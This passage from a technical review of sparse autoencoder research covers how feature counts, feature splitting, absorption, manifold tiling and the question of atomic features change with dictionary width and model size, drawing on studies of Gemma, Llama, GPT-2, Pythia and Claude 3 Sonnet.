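Few studies use the same method to compare the content of features across sizes of one model family. Cho, Wu and colleagues come closest in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). They counted features devoted to a single word, which are among the least abstract. In Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features, the share fell from 0.47 percent for Gemma 2 2B to 0.14 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Each percentage is a count divided by the width of one layer's dictionary, so the counts were about 77 and 23 features.

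The smaller share of single-word features in the 9B model than in the 2B model fits the idea that larger models have more abstract features, but the evidence is weak. A feature counts as single-word only if its top activation exceeds its second by at least 30 percent of the top value and one word accounts for at least 60 percent of its 20 strongest activations. This definition excludes a feature that fires on the same word every time if its two strongest activations are 10 and 9. The dictionaries also had about seven features per dimension for the 2B model and under five for the 9B model. Cho and colleagues found that wider dictionaries have a higher share of single-word features, so the lower ratio could account for some of the drop.

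The choice of dictionary had a far larger effect than model size. The share of single-word features in Gemma 2 9B was 46 times that in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with Llama Scope dictionaries. The models also differ, but part of the gap comes from the counting method. Llama Scope switches from TopK to a threshold after training, which changes how activations are distributed, and Cho and colleagues' count relies on activations. When they instead looked for decoder directions close to the embedding of one word, they found 2,872 single-word features in Llama Scope.

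Liu and Deng also studied the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2. They counted features that promote a coherent group of tokens, meaning the ten tokens a feature promotes most are similar in spelling and in embedding, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24.01 percent of features qualified in the 2B model and 25.62 percent in the 9B. However, they set the cutoffs separately for each model, at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through. By construction, about half the features at that layer pass each test in either model, so the similar averages are weak evidence about the effect of size.

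A comparison across model families is more suggestive. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained dictionaries on the embeddings of three models to find features that mark a noun as plural. They then swapped a feature's value between sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia 70M, eight features had a sizable effect. Some were specialized. One responded mostly to people, such as "women" and "children", and another to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each had one dominant plural feature and only two or three lesser ones.

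One general plural feature is more abstract than separate ones for people and objects. But the Pythia dictionary had 16 features per dimension, compared with seven or eight for the larger models, and a dictionary with more features per dimension may divide a concept more finely. The three models also differ in training data and vocabulary. And because embeddings are fixed before the first layer runs, the result isn't evidence about abstractions that a model builds over many layers.

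The Gemma 3 dictionaries would allow a better test, but their published interpretability scores cover only the 1B model.

### Naming features after their strongest activations

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it most strongly, but most of its activations are weaker, and critics object that the name may not fit these. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They argue that, by Claude 3 Opus's ratings, the text at a typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that all four of the features they rated become less specific as activation weakens. For example, the Golden Gate feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure activates weakly on instructions about which holes to use for particular machine parts.

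How well a feature's name fits can depend on how strongly the feature is active. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only 25 percent of the tokens were Arabic, but above an activation of 5, 98 percent were. Across all the tokens on which it fired, 81 percent were Arabic, so this feature's name fits both its typical and its strongest activations.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that setting weak ones to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues make the first point more strongly for the one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. They admit that for deeper models the argument rests on conjecture. The argument also compares activations one at a time, but a feature may have so many weak activations that together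 they matter.

Steering doesn't settle the dispute, because it tests features far outside their normal range. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This supports the claim that the feature's name fits at high activations, which the critics accept. Comparisons of model sizes are safer if they sample each feature across its whole range, as Bricken and colleagues did in their blind scoring. Otherwise a feature may seem to represent one abstract concept only because nobody examined its weaker activations.

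### Untrained models

If interpretability scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK sparse autoencoders to each trained model and to versions with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

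A language model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each dictionary. To score an explanation, the researchers showed the language model passages with some tokens highlighted and asked whether the feature fires on those tokens. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

Scores rose with model size in the random versions as well as the trained ones, so learning can't be the whole explanation. This makes rising scores weak evidence of richer features. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rose because the dictionaries got wider. They used 64 features per dimension, which gives 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. A wider dictionary may have more specific features, which are easier to describe.

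Random models score well largely because they preserve information about which token is present. One feature from a randomized Pythia 6.9B fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and another fires on "tasks". Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The researchers could make little sense of the other features.

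Random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to recover them. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks can preserve this structure and may even strengthen it.

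Solinsky and Pakhomov reached a similar result with a different measure. Their dictionaries explained about the same share of variance in an untrained Pythia 70M as in the trained one. They conclude that training gives the activations a structure more useful for producing language, but doesn't make them more regular. The dictionaries probably did well on the untrained model largely because it assigns each token the same random vector every time, which lets a dictionary devote a feature to each common token. They did not compare interpretability scores.

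In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others. Even successful steering therefore doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the units the language model itself uses.

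The restriction on movement is fairly loose, however. It requires a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. Random directions are almost perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so this leaves plenty of room to learn.

Other measures do separate trained models from untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high explanation scores for an untrained GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the researchers retrained the dictionary from a different random seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw coordinates of activation vectors, without an autoencoder. Its open-ended search of three untrained models found only one candidate feature, which fired on unrelated tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

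The most useful measure of abstraction so far is what Heap and colleagues call token entropy, which is higher when a feature's activation is spread over more distinct tokens. A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control also had high entropy and its features made no sense. But in the trained Pythia 6.9B, some features had both high entropy and an accurate explanation, as an abstract feature should. Heap and colleagues plot the two measures together only for that model, so it is still unclear whether such features become more common as models grow.

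## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

A wider dictionary trained on the same subject model splits some general features into several more specific ones (feature splitting) and adds features for concepts that the narrower dictionary missed altogether. Both changes can look like effects of model size if the larger subject model also has the wider dictionary.

### Splitting in the one-layer model

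Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on their one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

The single feature in the narrowest dictionary seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At the next width, three features together covered those tokens. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes readable text, as opposed to an image, for example. The team inferred this from its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. To check, they decoded the passages that activated each feature most strongly and found readable text only in the third feature's passages.

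The letter and digit features predict much the same tokens, except that the digit feature predicts digits far less strongly. This is probably due to tokenization. Neighboring digits merge into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another. The split between the two features therefore reflects a real difference in what comes next.

Tracing such splits requires a measure that can link a general feature to a specific one. Suppose a general feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific feature fires with strength 1 on ten of those. The cosine between their activations over all tokens is 10/√(100 × 10), or 0.32, which looks like a weak match. Over only the ten tokens where the specific feature fires, the cosine is 1. Bricken and colleagues calculate the cosine twice, once over each feature's own tokens, and link the two features if the higher value exceeds about 0.4.

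They used this measure to follow three features for technical writing from the narrowest dictionary into wider ones. One of them, for "the" in mathematical writing, promotes fairly generic words. In a wider dictionary, a feature for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Features can merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the links do not form a simple tree.

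Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. The narrow dictionary had many features that fired on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Such features seemed unnecessary in an MLP layer, since the model can predict what usually follows a token without one. Wider dictionaries contained many features for "P", each for a different context and with different effects on the output, which the narrow dictionary had apparently combined into one.

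### San Francisco and earthquakes in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger model. They searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for features whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The number of live features rose about twelvefold, from 1 million to 12 million, so the San Francisco features multiplied at nearly the same rate as live features overall. This is a single hand-picked example, so we can't tell from it whether that rate is typical.

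The two wider dictionaries had a group of earthquake features in the same region of activation space. The narrowest dictionary had none there, and even its nearest features seemed unrelated to earthquakes. The earthquake features therefore look like a new concept, since there was no general feature nearby for them to have split from. But the team examined only a few neighborhoods and did not count how many of the added features represented new concepts.

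### Counting the new features

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and colleagues attempted such a count on GPT-2 small. They used eight dictionaries from one layer, with 768 to 98,304 features. Their most detailed comparison is between the two smallest, which have 768 and 1,536 features.

One comparison matched each feature in the wider dictionary to the feature in the narrower one with the highest decoder cosine. A feature that fires on the word "with" had a nearly identical match, with a cosine of 0.99. A feature for "make sure" had no counterpart, and its nearest neighbors had cosines of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 where the "make sure" feature was inactive to 3.29 where it was active. That is an increase of 0.59, compared with only 0.29 for the wider dictionary.

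They then copied features from the wider dictionary into the narrower one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. A feature that carries missing information should reduce the error, while a duplicate should increase it. If a concept is present with strength 10 and the narrow dictionary already reconstructs it at 9, adding a duplicate raises the total to 18 and the squared error from 1 to 64. The results for all 1,536 features were:

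| Highest cosine with a narrow feature | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

The cosine cutoff predicted the effect of copying for 80 percent of features. By this cutoff, 657 features (43 percent) were novel, although the summary of the work says about 35 percent. Using the change in error instead would give 909 features (59 percent). This count is higher because a feature can have a fairly close match and still add something. At a cosine of 0.7, about half the squared length of a feature's direction is perpendicular to its match.

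Copying all 657 novel features into the narrow dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent. Bussmann and colleagues also replaced groups of narrow features with their close matches from the wider dictionary, which mostly lowered L0, the number of active features per token. So some of the wider dictionary's extra features represent information the narrow one missed, while others represent information it already captured, but with fewer active features.

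They then collected novel features from successive widths into hybrid dictionaries, retraining the decoder as they went. A hybrid with about 40,000 features reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But reconstruction is easier for the hybrids because they use far more features at once. One with 10,485 features had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. The better reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more than half of the wide dictionary was redundant.

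The same group extended this work in a longer paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which followed the GPT-2 dictionaries through four doublings, up to 12,288 features, and found novel features each time. Some features in the wider dictionaries closely matched several features in the narrower ones, similar to the merging in the one-layer model. The paper also covers two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, for which the team lowered the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.4 after exploratory analysis. Shares of novel features under different cutoffs can't be compared, so this work doesn't show whether larger models gain more new features from the same increase in width.

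Two dictionaries of equal width trained with different random seeds also contain features without close matches in each other, and copying those across might reduce the error too. Some of the 43 percent could therefore come from retraining rather than from the extra width. Comparing the result with a second dictionary of 768 features would show how much.

He et al. give a smaller example from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. They took one feature that fires on harmful historical events and collected its nearest neighbors, six from each of two dictionaries with 32,768 features and 24 from one with 131,072. All 36 concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The widest dictionary had a feature that fired only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower dictionaries was a general feature for historical movements. They conclude that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features,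 not just frequent combinations of existing ones.

The Brexit feature is weaker evidence for this than the earthquake features. A general feature for historical movements may well have covered Brexit already, in which case the new feature came from splitting. He et al. also took four times as many neighbors from the wide dictionary as from either narrow one, which gave the wide dictionary more chances to show a specific topic. Copying the Brexit feature into a narrow dictionary, as in the GPT-2 experiments, would be a better test.

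### Which concepts get a feature?

When Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their dictionaries covered sets of related concepts, they found that the dictionary with eleven features for San Francisco has none for some London boroughs. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any of the five explanations specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail this test, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

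Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million features. The procedure could have missed a few, since a borough's feature might be only the sixth most active or have a poor explanation. But the gap is large, and the dictionary clearly lacks separate features for some of what Sonnet can recall.

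A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The study therefore measures only which concepts have a dedicated feature, not all the concepts the dictionary can express.

The team next asked what decides whether a concept gets a feature. They took between 100 and 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then counted how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. The counts have some errors because, for example, "lead" usually doesn't mean the metal. In every category, common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries had features for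 rarer concepts.

A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency consistently a little below 1/N, where N is the number of live features in the dictionary. For the three dictionaries, 1/N is about one in a million, one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by N, the curves showing how likely a concept was to have a feature nearly coincided for all three dictionaries. They speculate that this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

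By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live features before it is likely to have one solely for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times the number of live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. If 65 percent of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the total would have to be nearly 2.9 billion. Each feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so on a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, as in Gemma 3 27B, a billion features would take almost 11 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model itself.

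Rare concepts also require more training data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features. With a hypothetical minimum of 100 examples, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require 100 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, with an exponent of 0.65. With k features active per token, T training tokens and M features, the average feature is active on kT/M tokens. If T grows as M^0.65, that average shrinks as M^−0.35, so going from one million features to 16 million leaves the average feature with about 38 percent as many examples. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break down, because otherwise the number of examples per feature would approach zero.

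The frequency rule comes from one subject model and from concepts that a word search can count. It may not hold for a concept like sarcasm, which has no fixed vocabulary. Sonnet's training data was also very similar to the autoencoder's, so the study can't separate their effects. If the rule holds for other models, using dictionaries of equal width to compare model sizes would be a problem, because they would mostly cover the same common concepts in a small model and a large one and would miss much of the rare knowledge that the large model is more likely to have.

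### Measures that improve with width

Gao and colleagues tested whether the features themselves improve as dictionaries grow, mostly on GPT-2 small. They used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as classifying sentiment and identifying base64. For each task, they fit a logistic regression to one feature at a time and recorded the lowest loss. Wider dictionaries generally had lower losses, so they were more likely to contain a feature close to the concept each task tested.

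Part of that improvement could be luck, because a wider dictionary offers more candidates and the score depends only on the best one. Splitting pushes the score down, since a task such as sentiment needs a single feature that covers all kinds of positive or negative text. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

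They also tested how well simple token patterns could explain each feature. An automatic method takes passages that activate the feature and finds the shortest ending of each passage that still activates it. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding to see which ones matter, and the ones that don't become wildcards in the pattern. Each pattern is scored on precision, the share of its matches on which the feature fires, and recall, the share of the feature's activations that it matches.

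Many explanation scores don't adequately account for precision. For example, earlier researchers found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" scored highly, even though it wrongly covers every other use of the word. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse in wider dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Scores that reward broad explanations could therefore hide feature splitting.

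The token patterns generally explained features better in dictionaries with more features and fewer of them active at once. When the team replaced the real feature activations with the patterns' predictions and ran the rest of GPT-2, wider, sparser dictionaries also gave a lower loss. But these patterns can describe only simple features, so better scores may partly mean that features are more closely tied to particular tokens. That would fit the higher share of single-word features that Cho and colleagues found in wider dictionaries. A more flexible score, measured on 400 random features per dictionary, showed no clear trend with width.

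Another measure is how widely a feature affects the output. The team deleted one feature at a time and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible token, at the current position and later ones. To calculate an effective number of affected outputs, they squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided it by the sum of the squared changes. For example, changes of (4, 0, 0, 0) give 16/16, or 1, and changes of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 16/4, or 4. By this measure, deleting a feature typically affected 10 to 14 percent of the outputs, compared with about 60 percent for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Effects generally became more concentrated as dictionaries grew.

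Increasing L0, the number of active features per token, also made the token-pattern explanations worse but improved the classification scores and concentrated the effects of deletion, until L0 approached the dimension of the residual stream. Widening the dictionary alone doesn't solve the problem of mixed features. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning.

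### Features that miss similar text

None of these measures shows directly whether a feature fires every time it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by collecting 15 short passages that activate a feature and asking a language model to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. The language model saw the original passages but no description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the score.

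Sensitivity fell as dictionaries widened. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 at about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled, from about 7 to 14 percent. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for how often features fire. It also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, for both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, including the Matryoshka design, a version of which Gemma Scope 2 uses to limit such misses.

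A feature can have a clear meaning and still miss many examples. In one dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages written to imitate ones that activate the feature, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't seem to explain the misses, because human judges in a blind comparison found 79 percent of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature.

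However, people can miss the exact condition that activates a feature. For example, a language model imitating passages that activate the base64 feature for readable text might write plausible base64 that decodes to nonsense, and a human judge would probably not notice. The feature would correctly stay inactive, but the test would count a miss. Templeton and colleagues raised the same concern about measuring sensitivity, noting that many features may represent something more specific than their examples suggest. If splitting produces more features of this kind, some of the decline reflects finer distinctions instead of unreliable features.

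The test also leaves out most of what a very wide dictionary adds. Tian and colleagues included a feature only if it had at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens and at least 90 percent of the shortened passages still activated it. This excluded 51 percent of features at the narrower width and 79 percent at the wider one. By the frequency rule, the rarest concepts with a feature in a million-feature dictionary occur about once in a million tokens, so they would appear only about twice in the sample. The measured decline therefore applies to common features, and the sensitivity of rare ones is unknown.

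## Why do features split, and is there a fixed set to find?

Features split mainly because training favors reconstructing each activation from few active features, and several specific features can often do this more efficiently than one general feature. Researchers disagree about whether features in a wide enough dictionary would stop splitting and settle into a fixed set of concepts. If such a set exists, researchers could ask how much of it each subject model contains; otherwise, every list of features partly reflects the width and sparsity they chose.

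### Absorption

Suppose the subject model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction w, where s and w are perpendicular and have length 1. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is s + w. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct it. A second dictionary could keep s for all other S words and use a single feature along s + w for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly. On "short", the second has one active feature instead of two and a total activation of √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2, so either kind of sparsity penalty is lower. But its "starts with S" feature no longer fires on "short".

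Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it with artificial data. They trained an autoencoder with four features on four concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all four. They then changed the data so that a specific concept appeared only alongside a more general one. The general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific concept's feature took on the sum of the two directions. The other two features stayed correct.

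To look for absorption in a language model, they tested whether Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries had features for the first letter of a word. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, to recognize each letter. No Gemma Scope dictionary they tested had features as accurate as the probes. In one dictionary from layer 3, a feature fires on most words that start with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the S feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

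The model uses that contribution. For the word "short", deleting this feature changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other feature did. After the team removed the probe's direction from the feature, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect.

A word counted as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the features for its first letter activated, and one other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption became more common as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell. It also appeared in dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several features absorb the letter together or the first-letter feature activates weakly. However, a word's first letter never changes, so spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, and looser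 hierarchies may show less absorption.

Ordinary splitting is easier to handle than absorption. One of the same dictionaries has separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which a researcher can combine. With absorption, the general feature looks intact and its gaps are hard to predict. Absorption may explain some of the misses that Tian and colleagues found in wider dictionaries. It could also make a comparison of model sizes misleading. If the larger model has the wider dictionary, its city feature might fail to fire on "Paris" while the smaller model's fires, even though both models represent Paris as a city.

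### Merged concepts

Absorption happens when one concept implies another, but a dictionary can also merge concepts that are independent. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each color and shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one.

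Merging takes up more of the dictionary, so it becomes practical as the dictionary widens. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 separate features, or 100 merged features, one for each color-shape pair. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but merging still helps because each merged feature frees one of the k active features to represent something else.

Merging works well only if the two concepts keep the same relative strength. Suppose "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 2, so the activation is (1, 2). A "blue square" feature along (1, 1) can reconstruct this as (1.5, 1.5) at best, which leaves a squared error of 0.5, while separate features leave no error. A dictionary gains less from merging when the strengths vary more independently.

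### Tiling a continuous concept

Some concepts, such as temperature, age and hue, vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colors along smooth curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. Moving an activation along one of these manifolds changed the model's predictions smoothly.

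A continuous concept has no natural number of features. If a concept's activations form a circle of radius 1, four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly. But a point halfway between two of them needs both, with a total activation of 1.41. That total falls to 1.08 with eight evenly spaced features and to 1.01 with 24. More points also lie close enough to a single feature to need only that one. Each added feature therefore lowers the sparsity penalty a little, even though four features could already represent the whole circle. Covering a manifold with many narrow features is called tiling.

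Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. They worry that a dictionary could spend its features on tiling common concepts instead of covering rare ones, and they built a model of this trade-off. Let p_i be the probability that concept i is present, n_i the number of features the dictionary gives it, and L_i(n_i) the resulting loss when it is present. With M features in total, the best dictionary minimizes

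$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = M$$

If every concept is either present or absent, one feature per concept is enough, and the best dictionary of M features covers the M most common concepts. This fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Now suppose every concept is continuous and its loss falls as n to the power −β. Suppose also that the i-th most common concept occurs with a probability proportional to i to the power −(1+α). A larger α means that concepts become rare more quickly, and a smaller β means that the benefits of tiling run out more slowly. One more feature for concept i lowers the total loss by about p_i β n_i^−(1+β). In the best allocation this saving is the same for every concept, which gives

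$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is smaller than β, the most common concepts take a shrinking share of the features as the dictionary grows, and the number of concepts covered rises in proportion to M. If α is larger than β, the most common concepts keep a fixed share, and the number of concepts covered rises only as M to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary 100 times wider covers only about 40 times as many concepts.

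A single continuous concept can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common concept continuous and set α to 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features all tiled the most common one.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a real model. One of their experiments suggests the problem may be milder in practice. When the points varied in their distance from the center as well as their angle, the autoencoders did not tile the shape, and the loss leveled off early. The same might happen with real concepts that vary in strength. The allocation model also assumes each feature serves only one concept, which isn't true when features absorb or merge.

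Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries fall between the two extremes. Some features cover a narrow range of a continuous concept, others overlap redundantly, and no small group cleanly represents the whole concept. Their tests on artificial manifolds showed that splitting depends strongly on L0, the number of features active at once, as well as on width. A small, fixed group of features represented each manifold best when L0 was about four. With fewer active features, the manifold was split among unrelated groups, and with many more, redundant features fired at each point.

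### The case against a fixed set

Rotating all eight features on the circle by ten degrees gives another dictionary that works just as well, so a continuous concept may have no unique set of features. Leask and colleagues make a broader case, calling a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). Their stitching experiments had already shown that each dictionary they compared with a wider one was incomplete. To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's features.

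A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. One meta-SAE, trained on a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 small, learned to rebuild their directions from 2,304 "meta-features", using about four for each direction. It explained 55 percent of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's meta-features included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

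The meta-features carry information about the features they make up. Given explanations of the meta-features active for one feature, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Leask and colleagues conclude that wide dictionaries consist partly of combinations of features found in narrower ones, and they recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

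But the decomposition leaves out 45 percent of the variance, which may include much of what makes each feature distinctive. "Scientist", "famous" and "German" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein. Absorption would also produce the parts for initial letters, since an "Einstein" feature that has absorbed "starts with E" contains that direction. So the experiment is good evidence that many features in this dictionary are mixtures, but it doesn't show whether their components are atomic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

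### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that atomic features exist and work out what dictionaries should then look like. They also assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of "atoms", that these directions don't overlap too much, and that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features. Any dictionary with fewer features than there are atoms must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

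The "blue square" dictionary is an exception to this result only because the colors and shapes in that example have fixed strengths. Much of the disagreement about whether a fixed set of features exists therefore depends on how freely the strengths of related concepts vary in subject models, which nobody has measured well.

Real dictionaries are probably too narrow to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues also proved what they call the recovery principle. Under this principle, a dictionary that uses the right number of active features and trains to nearly the lowest possible loss recovers the most common atoms first. The proof guarantees recovery for any atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit.

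This guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to i^−1.5, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the cube root of the dictionary's width. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, it covers about 50 atoms, ignoring the constant. In the team's simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

The theory makes three predictions. Many features in a narrow dictionary should have matches in every wider one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts. A wide enough dictionary should contain both general features and their more specific versions, even if some general features disappear at intermediate widths.

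Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6 percent of features for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match (a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five wider dictionaries.

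That cutoff could count some split features as matches. If "pet" and "dog" are perpendicular directions, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of 0.707 with "pet", just enough to pass. Matching features by their activations is a useful check, because a feature that fires only on dogs would usually correlate poorly with one that fires on all pets. By that method, 59.7 percent of the Gemini features and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron features had matches at every larger width, so the result mostly holds.

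Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, produced matching directions at most 15 percent of the time. Similarity between the collections alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap.

For the third prediction, they looked for features that recognize groups and subgroups of word beginnings, places and species. On average, features recognized every level of these hierarchies best in the two widest dictionaries. In the Gemini dictionaries, the general feature for words beginning with "a" lost many of its cases and then regained them. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which it fired:

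| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

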